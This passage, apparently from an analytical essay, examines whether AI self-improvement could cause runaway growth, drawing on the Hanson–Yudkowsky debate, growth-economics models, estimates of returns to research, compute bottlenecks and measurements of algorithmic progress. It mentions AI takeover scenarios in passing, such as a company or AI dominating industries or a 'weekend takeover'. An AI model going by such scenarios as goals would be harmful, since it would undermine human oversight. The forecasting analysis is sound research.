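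Kremer's illustrative estimates are $\phi = 2/5$ and $\psi = 6/5$. With $\phi$ below 1 and a fixed population, technology keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each year. So if he is roughly right, better ideas had to lead to more inventors, as well as to further ideas, to cause the acceleration.

### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson's favourite example of an older loop is tools that improve tools. In the opening chapters of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate book, he imagines a venture capitalist reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, then use the improved tools to do it again. It will keep nearly all of the results secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

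Even a tiny chance of success might make UberTool a good investment. Hanson asked what would convince anyone that it had even that chance. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals video conferencing, email and the first mouse the public had seen. Hanson thought this should have been ideal for a takeoff, because Engelbart had the most powerful invention of the century, a detailed and mostly correct picture of what to build with it, and a skilled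 team for many years.

Engelbart expected that using his team's tools to improve those same tools would take him far, though he never claimed that he could take over the world. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. According to Hanson, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually build up in a large community of tool makers and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from traveling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software. He asked why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable, it is reasonable to expect a single AI or a small team of AIs to succeed at the same thing.

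Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", chapter 24 of the book, that Engelbart's loop improved too little of the work. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting on a screen is better than using a typewriter. But suppose he thought that fighting the typewriter took up ten times as much of a writer's effort as it really does. Then the 20 percent gain he expected would really be 2 percent, because the computer doesn't help with thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that no software could reach.

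Most of the progress a laboratory relies on also comes from outside it. If a team creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky thought a gain that small would be too small to notice, since companies and universities routinely keep their own scientists more than 10 percent below their potential. If both limits applied to Engelbart, the 20 percent gain he expected would shrink to 0.02 percent.

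These numbers are made up, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper by Engelbart. Still, his explanation is largely compatible with Hanson's. If the thousands of small insights come from a large community, a small team will produce only a small share of its own progress.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether an AI could escape this. Yudkowsky thought it could if the tool were itself a mind that took over more and more of the thinking that the outside world now does. Hanson didn't see why AIs would gain a bigger cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. Many copies of an AI could plausibly replace a community of builders, but they would have more trouble replacing the users, because some faults in a tool show up only when people try to use it for their own purposes.

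Engelbart's laboratory is also only one case, and it ended partly because it lost its funding. It shows that a promising effort to use tools to build better tools can fail to produce runaway improvement, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens.

### Chips that design chips

Chip designers need powerful computers to design the next generation of chips. A commenter, Tim Tyler, used this to argue that Moore's Law was already recursive. In "Sustained Strong Recursion", chapter 41, Yudkowsky proposed testing this by changing the output of the loop and seeing how much the rate of improvement changes.

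He explains the test with money. Suppose two people each unexpectedly receive $10,000. The first always invests half of any windfall, so they will earn more from then on and invest part of those earnings too. The second buys a single $100 bond every year regardless, so the windfall won't change how much they invest. Both invest, but only the first has a strong loop.

For chips, he imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier or later. He guessed that computing power would double every nineteen months with the older computers and every seventeen with the newer ones, instead of every eighteen. At the usual pace, computers become about a hundred times as powerful in ten years, so a hundredfold improvement would speed up the engineers' work by only about 6 percent. This implies an elasticity of about 0.01, where elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input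 rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed.

Yudkowsky didn't work at Intel and said he was ready to be corrected. His answer might also be very different for a larger change, since no one could lay out a modern chip by hand. Computers may have been essential to sustaining Moore's Law without speeding it up. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* notes that the research spending needed to sustain the trend rose drastically. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the loop can use up its gains just to maintain the old pace.

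The same essay shows how a company can lose money on a feedback loop even when the loop works. A manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on production pays $5 million for a process that is 3 percent more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so it takes over sixteen years to pay for itself. Research raises profits, and profits can pay for more research, but each round returns too little to fund a larger one.

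Yudkowsky contrasted Intel's engineers with imagined researchers who run on the computers they are improving. Chips six doublings ahead of their own would make those researchers work 64 times as fast.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" in two ways. One meaning was a loop of factors that help one another, but Hanson said such loops are common and needn't accelerate growth. The other was accelerating growth itself, and he said it was an open question whether faster researchers would produce it. He also asked what separates the "tremendous" effect of a strong loop from the "fractional" effect of a weak one. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop can stall for a very long time, and said recursion was a difference between two versions of a system.

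I think Hanson is right that there's no natural line here. Yudkowsky's test is still useful because it measures how strong a loop is, whether or not we call it recursive.

### Writing, schooling and science

Writing, schools and science come closest to self-redesign among the older feedback loops because they change how people think. Writing lets people check an argument too long to hold in their heads, including arguments about how to reason. Schools produce the next generation of teachers. Scientists can use experiments and statistics to find better ways of running experiments. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought computers had not yet improved human thinking even as much as the Scientific Revolution had.

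Yet these loops haven't led to runaway growth either. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that teachers teach other teachers without causing "a runaway spiral of educational brilliance". It argues that human intelligence limits teaching. A brilliant teacher can pass on better methods but can't make a student's brain learn twice as fast.

Every pupil also has to start from the beginning, so much of each generation's effort goes into relearning what the previous one knew. The loss of bone tools in Tasmania suggests that a small population can fail even at that. Writing makes such losses much less likely, but it doesn't greatly reduce the time each person needs to learn.

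This supports Yudkowsky's view that the fixed brain matters. People have been improving their methods of thought for thousands of years, but this hasn't led to explosive improvement in those methods. An AI that could put a better method directly into its successors would avoid some of the relearning. Even so, better methods might get harder to discover, as they may have for people.

### What could set an AI's loop apart

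If loops are common, the useful comparison is in how they work. Four measures seem to matter most:

- **Share of the work reached.** This is how much of the work of improvement the loop itself makes faster or better. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, automating half of the tasks in AI research is loosely like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90 percent is like having ten times as many.
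- **Gain per round.** A loop can reach all of the work and still add very little each time.
- **Time per round.** A loop that adds 10 percent a month roughly triples its output every year. One that doubles its output every 25 years grows by less than 3 percent a year. Ord calls this generation time a neglected part of the subject.
- **Whether humans must take part.** If they must, the loop has to wait for people to grow up, learn, think and agree with one another.

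Here is how the older loops compare. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of these directly:

| Loop | Share of the work reached | Gain per round | Time per round | Must humans take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and ideas | Nearly all, because more people can do more of every task | Tiny at first, then larger as population grew | About 25 years | Yes, as the inventors and as the product |
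| Chips that design chips | Design calculations, but little of the engineers' thinking or the building of factories | Probably small | A few years | Yes |
| Engelbart's laboratory | Writing, filing and communication within one team | Probably small | Perhaps months | Yes |
| Writing, schooling and science | Methods and stored knowledge, but not the brain | Occasionally large, but hard to repeat | Years to decades | Yes |

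All of these loops need humans. An AI that could do all of AI research could improve itself without them, and its loop would cover far more of the work than Engelbart's did. Each cycle could also be much shorter than a human generation, though training a new model would still take time. These seem to me better reasons than recursion itself for thinking AI might be different.

But they don't require an AI to redesign its architecture. Suppose AIs with a fixed architecture found ways to run on half as much computing power. The same machines could then run twice as many of them, and they could all look for further savings. This would be Kremer's loop with AIs in place of people, except that each new worker would take a moment to copy instead of twenty years to raise. Also, people began having fewer children as they got richer, which wouldn't happen with AIs.

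Self-redesign could add to this by making each AI a better researcher. Yudkowsky thinks better minds differ greatly from faster or more numerous ones, since a chimpanzee can't do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five. If he's right, the gain per round could be much larger than in any loop that only adds workers. We can't infer how large from the older loops, because none of them changed the design of the brain.

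The share of the work that a loop covers also depends on where you draw the boundary. Kremer's loop covered nearly everything because it included the whole world. UberTool would have had to do the same inside one company. Yudkowsky similarly argued that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 probably couldn't use it to take over the world, because they wouldn't have the factories to make more. An AI company that automates its research but buys its chips and electricity from others contains only part of the loop. The world economy might grow considerably faster as a result, even if no single company could pull far ahead of it.

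## When one improving factor can accelerate the whole

Whether an AI company that automates only its own research can keep speeding up depends on how much each improvement helps find the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard model from growth economics to work this out. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. They think people use "recursive self-improvement" too inconsistently, so they ask instead when AI would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed.

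### The condition for acceleration

The model starts from Charles Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, which has the same form as the general equation in Kremer's paper. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $R$ the research effort that goes into improving it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. As in Kremer's equation, $\phi$ measures how much past improvements help find new ones.

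The growth rate of $A$ is $dA/dt$ divided by $A$. Suppose $A$ rises by 1 percent while $R$ stays fixed. Improvements then arrive $\phi$ percent faster, but $A$ is also 1 percent larger, so the growth rate rises only if $\phi$ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which estimates of $\phi$ are well below 1. Those industries need more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate.

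AI adds a second route. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Suppose that raising algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent raises capability by $a$ percent, and that raising capability by 1 percent raises research effort by $b$ percent. The total elasticity of $dA/dt$ with respect to $A$ is then

$$E = \phi + \lambda a b$$

and growth accelerates only if $E$ is above 1. Because the effects multiply along the route through AI, one weak link weakens all of it. If more capable AIs add nothing to research effort, it doesn't matter how much better algorithms improve their capability.

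To see what the threshold means, suppose the first doubling of $A$ takes a year:

- If $E$ is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last, and the tenth takes nearly two years. AI is still improving AI, but growth is slowing down.
- If $E$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If $E$ is 1.1, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last, and the tenth takes a little over six months. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into about fifteen years.

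These outcomes differ completely in the long run but are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes about thirteen months in the first case and eleven in the last, and measurements of AI progress are much too rough to detect that difference reliably.

The condition also shows why automating all AI research would not guarantee acceleration, though Good assumed it would. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, $E$ can stay below 1 even when AI does all the work. $E$ might also rise above 1 for a few years and then fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

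### Gains that add and gains that multiply

Architecture is only one of the things that determine algorithmic efficiency, so its effect on the loop depends on how it combines with the others. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If the two processes start out using equal resources, each accounts for 50 of every 100 units. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even if the second process used no resources, the total would still be 50, so overall efficiency would only double.

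If the two efficiencies multiply instead, so that $A = A_1 A_2$, a tenfold gain in either one always makes the whole ten times as efficient.

When costs add, a great deal depends on how large a share the improving process had to begin with:

| Share of the cost at the start | Overall gain if the process improves tenfold | Overall gain if the process becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
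| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Additive costs also weaken the feedback loop as the second process improves. In the example with equal halves, improving the second process by 1 percent improves the whole by 0.5 percent at first, but by only 0.09 percent after the tenfold gain. So if the route through AI would otherwise have contributed 1.2 to $E$, it contributes 0.6 at the start and 0.11 later. Progress might speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also starts to improve the first process.

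Progress can also stall because a process is close to its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already run at 50 percent efficiency, nobody can improve them more than twofold.

In training, the gains from a new network design mostly multiply with other gains. If a design needs half as much computation to reach a given capability, and new chips do three times as much computation per dollar, training becomes six times cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues model capability as depending on algorithmic efficiency times training computation, though some algorithmic gains depend on the size of the AI model. The gains don't fully multiply in some cases, such as when a design reduces the computation in only one part of the network, since the other parts still need as much as before.

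Research as a whole looks more like the additive case. Somebody has to think of the design, try it on small networks, train a large one, and test the result, and the total time is the sum of these steps. If training takes half of that time, even instant training would only double the speed of research. So a better architecture can greatly reduce the cost of training but speed up research by much less.

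Even a gain that passes through completely may be only a level effect, because growth accelerates afterwards only if $E$ is above 1.

Architecture may also be one of the last things AI helps with. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as with making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes more. They argue this from first principles and do not present it as a finding. If they are right, architecture could hold back an early acceleration, which is nearly the opposite of the role Yudkowsky gave it.

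### How far AI research is from the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate of whether AI research already meets the condition. To do this, they rearrange it as

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} \times b \times a > 1$$

The first term, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when both grow steadily. They assume both have been tripling every year, so the return is 1.

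They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. From past models, they estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those seven points triple research effort, which means about 15 percent more effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

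The actual figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9 percent per point, whereas 15 percent per point would give roughly a tenfold gain.

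The 9 percent figure is generous. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2 to 4 percent per point. The staff were also judging their own productivity, but research effort includes experiments that AI may not speed up at all.

However, the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit per point seems to be rising. If the first eight points made researchers only 30 percent more productive and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the later points would have been worth about 15 percent each, right at the threshold.

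The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5 times a year, for the initial training of the largest models, to 10 times a year for all the methods that go into a model. If research effort triples every year in each case, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
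|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than before but algorithms aren't improving any faster, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

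AI researchers' contribution can also be estimated without surveys, from the share of a company's research budget spent on running them. This works if the company spends efficiently, because it will then spend more on whatever contributes more. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates which imply that one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. For each point to raise total research effort by 15 percent, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of the budget. No company has published its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

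Together, these estimates make it more likely than not that AI research was below the threshold over this period. They are weak evidence about the next few years, because the most important number is rising and nobody has measured it directly.

Crossing the threshold might also have narrower effects than people expect. The loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in work whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. AI could then get better at AI research very quickly without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy.

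### Growth on a fixed stock of chips

The 9 percent figure describes a period when people still did most of the research. Supporters of a software-only explosion ask what would happen once AI did all of it, with no new chips. Each improvement in efficiency would let the company run more AI researchers on the same machines. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to $A$, and nothing else limits research, Jones's equation becomes

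$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \text{constant} \times A^{\lambda + \phi}$$

and growth accelerates if $\lambda + \phi$ is above 1. This is the same as saying that $\lambda/(1-\phi)$, the return to research, is above 1. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, this is the conventional test: if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the loop should be strong enough to explode.

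In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI probably passes the test. They conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. Forethought, the research organisation that published their report, says the first AIs able to fully automate AI development could then create dramatically better ones within months, without extra computing power.

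Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several estimates of the return, including Eth and Davidson's own, and adds a new one. The others come from Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | What it is based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | Not given | 1 to 4 |
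| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. Language models, the most relevant case, have the highest central value.

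Tadepalli argues that this test leaves out half the problem. It treats enough weak researchers as equivalent to a strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading scientists. He instead divides research into many tasks, all necessary, and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all.

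Efficiency and capability both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI's part of the work becomes very cheap, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in the additive case. If only capability improves, the company gets no more AI labour from its computing power and has to spread it over more tasks. So in his model, a new architecture that makes AI researchers cheaper to run can't sustain an acceleration unless AI also keeps taking over the remaining human tasks.

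Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both have to be above 1. He drew his inputs 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

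The capability estimate of 3.45 is less certain than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. He measures that length with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. But some short tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, may also be hard to automate. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that an AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

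In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add feedback from the rest of the economy. Research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, they fully automate software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite in the equations (a mathematical singularity) within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances quickly enough.

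In Cunningham and colleagues' version of this model, the effects of the loops add together. The 9 percent estimate corresponds to a score of a little under 0.6 for the software loop, where 1 is the threshold. If sales of better AI paid for enough new chips and data to add about 0.4 more, the combined system would cross the threshold. A joint acceleration would therefore be easier to reach than a software-only one, but slower, because selling products and building chips takes time. This supports the idea that AI research could be part of a large acceleration, but not that self-redesign could cause one by itself.

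### Whether experiments need more chips

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that research also requires experiments, which need chips. A company might suddenly have a million brilliant AI researchers, but if they all have to share the same computers, progress may hardly speed up.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists write it as $\sigma$. Above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of experiments. Below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. The table gives an illustration in which researchers and experiments start out equally important and the amount of computing power for experiments stays fixed:

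| $\sigma$ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | Unlimited |

The row for 0.5 has the same limit as the two processes with equal costs, because the formula is the same.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If computing power and employees can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee.

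They did, and Whitfill and Wu's first model gives $\sigma$ as 2.58. But the companies' models were also growing, so an experiment close to the size of the newest model needed more and more computing power. Their second model counts experiments of this size instead of raw computing power. The cost of such experiments rose faster than salaries, and the second model's estimate is –0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

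The answer therefore depends on the choice of model. An explosion is possible under the first estimate if the return to research is above 1, but under the second $\phi$ must be above 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had no direct data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also fits poorly with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development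 computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 percent into final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if it had been equally wrong every year, but nobody has shown that it was.

The first estimate is also less secure than it looks, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but this change moves the estimate below 1, the dividing line in their own definition.

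An explosion is much harder even in the middle case, where $\sigma$ is exactly 1. If researchers contribute half of research effort, the return to research has to be above 2, higher than every central value in the earlier table. If they contribute only a third, it has to be above 3.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up. This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, which take less compute to train as algorithms improve, but not if they always need models as large as the newest one. In that case, Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms improve the experiment and the final training run equally, so the number of large experiments a company can run stays the same.

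AI researchers might also get better at using trials on small networks to predict how a design will perform at full size. A single improvement would have only a level effect, so they would have to keep getting better at it to remove the bottleneck.

The historical data may not show what is possible. Companies have had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of small experiments, because they could always get more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might look for such algorithms and find methods nobody has needed so far. This is a reasonable hope, but there is no evidence yet of how much it would achieve.

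Ho and Whitfill think the debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. They also suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Until somebody does this, the compute objection is a serious reason for doubt but not a refutation. It seems strongest when applied to architecture. A company can test a new scaffold on an existing model, but it eventually has to train a large network to find out whether a new network design works at full size.

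### How long each round takes

In the equations so far, each improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, somebody has to finish designing, training and deploying a better AI before it can do any research. Ord shows that this delay, the generation time, determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, which is a date by which capability passes every finite level.

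Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th round of improvement and $\Delta A_n$ the amount it adds to capability. Ord's theorem is that there is a vertical asymptote if and only if

$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

For capability to pass every finite level in a finite time, infinitely many rounds have to fit into that time, because each round adds only a finite amount. They can fit only if they get shorter and shorter. The gains also have to add up to infinity, because otherwise capability levels off.

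Ord illustrates this with a toy case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. It works like Yudkowsky's folded version of Moore's law, with AI researchers who run on the computers they are improving. If the first doubling of speed takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year and the one after that half a year. The total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

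But it isn't enough for the rounds to get shorter, because they might not get shorter quickly enough. Compare Solomonoff's case with one in which the rounds take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on, and with another in which they halve until they reach a minimum of three months:

| Rounds completed | Time taken if rounds keep halving | Time taken if round $n$ takes $2/n$ years | Time taken if rounds halve to a three-month minimum |
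|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Just under 4 years | 5.9 years | 5.3 years |
| 100 | Just under 4 years | 10.4 years | 27.8 years |
| 1,000 | Just under 4 years | 15.0 years | 253 years |

Only the first case has an asymptote. In the second, the rounds shrink towards zero but their total length still grows without limit.

Whether an AI's capability reaches an asymptote depends mostly on how quickly its rounds of improvement get shorter, and surprisingly little on how much it gains in each round. Even an AI that multiplies its capability by an enormous and growing factor each round will never reach an asymptote if the rounds shorten too slowly. If they shorten fast enough, an AI can reach one even while adding less capability each round.

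Growth without an asymptote can still be extremely fast. In the last column, if each round doubles computing speed, speed eventually rises sixteenfold every year. Growth can also accelerate indefinitely with rounds of a fixed length, if each round adds a larger percentage than the last. Ord's result is therefore consistent with the condition that $E$ must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. It shows that growth can accelerate without a vertical asymptote, though the two are easy to confuse in models with instant feedback.

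It also limits what we can infer from measuring $E$. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the entire future course of the process, so an elasticity above 1 today doesn't guarantee an asymptote and one below 1 doesn't rule it out. Ord still counts such measurements as some evidence, but he would also track how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times can fall.

Generation times vary enormously. An AI can rewrite a scaffold in seconds, while improving pretraining (the first stage of training, on a large body of data) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better. Ord thinks an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold, without changing the model inside it, would improve somewhat but would be very unlikely to take off.

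Changing a network's design usually means retraining it, so improving AI through its architecture is one of the slower feedback loops. Better algorithms could shorten it. If efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, train a better one in the same time, or split the gain and get a somewhat better model somewhat sooner. If every round doubled efficiency and the company always split the gain evenly, each training run would take about 30 percent less time than the last. A first run of three months and all the runs after it would take about ten months in total.

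Nobody expects this to go on forever. Training consists of a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, and researchers also need time to test the result. Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum well above zero. He thinks it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over from people and generation times shorten, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit.

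He doesn't find this reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. That is still far slower than the weekend takeover that Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky. If pretraining a leading model takes months, a weekend is too short to redesign and retrain its network even once, so nearly all of the improvement would have to come from changes to the scaffold or small adjustments to the weights.

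## How much architecture has contributed to AI progress

Human researchers have been redesigning neural networks for years, usually one training run at a time. Their record is the best evidence so far of how much improved architectures have contributed to AI progress. This record also bears on the 2008 question of whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. But it is hard to interpret because nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly.

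### What the standard estimates measure

Researchers can test how capable a model is and estimate how much computation its developers used to train it. If a new model matches an older one after a tenth of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. In the simplest version, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability $C$ depends on efficiency $A$ and training computation $T$:

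$$C = A \times T \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{C}{T}$$

Efficiency is therefore a residual, the part of progress that computation doesn't explain. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, by subtracting the contribution of additional workers and machines from the growth in output. The problem is that this residual lumps new network designs together with better learning algorithms, better data, and any errors in the estimates of computation.

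Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They gathered more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted versions of this equation to them:

$$L = E + \frac{k_1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{k_2}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next word), $N$ is its number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that better algorithms act like extra weights and text, in amounts that grow exponentially over time. In their best fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. But they found that growth in computation contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

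This method assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is false and could bias the estimate in either direction. If companies with better algorithms use less data, the equation will underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to algorithms. If they use more data, the error is reversed. In one of his simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 93 percent in the first case and 16.5 percent in the second.

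Whitfill also notes that the exponent on data, $\beta$, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection bias caused the whole discrepancy, Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and a threefold gain each year would actually be a gain of about 13 percent. He calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two numbers could differ for many other reasons.

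Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review. The published estimates he collected there have error bars spanning efficiency gains from 1.1 to 300 times a year. He still thinks efficiency improves several times over each year, because different methods and individual cases support that conclusion. Including the training that follows pretraining, his best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Comparing individual models directly doesn't narrow the range much. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the yearly gain in capability from a fixed amount of computation ranges from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the same scale.

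### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Finding out which improvements make up the residual requires training models with and without each one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they have since revised. They set out to explain a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, their reading of the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

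The largest architectural change in that period was from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary as it goes. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to let each piece of text draw directly on the others.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights. They replaced its components with alternatives, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

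| Component | What it does | Gain from the better version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Sets how each unit responds to its input | 1.17 times |
| Position encoding | Tells the network the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| Normalisation | Keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser | Turns errors into new weights | 1.67 times |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05 times |

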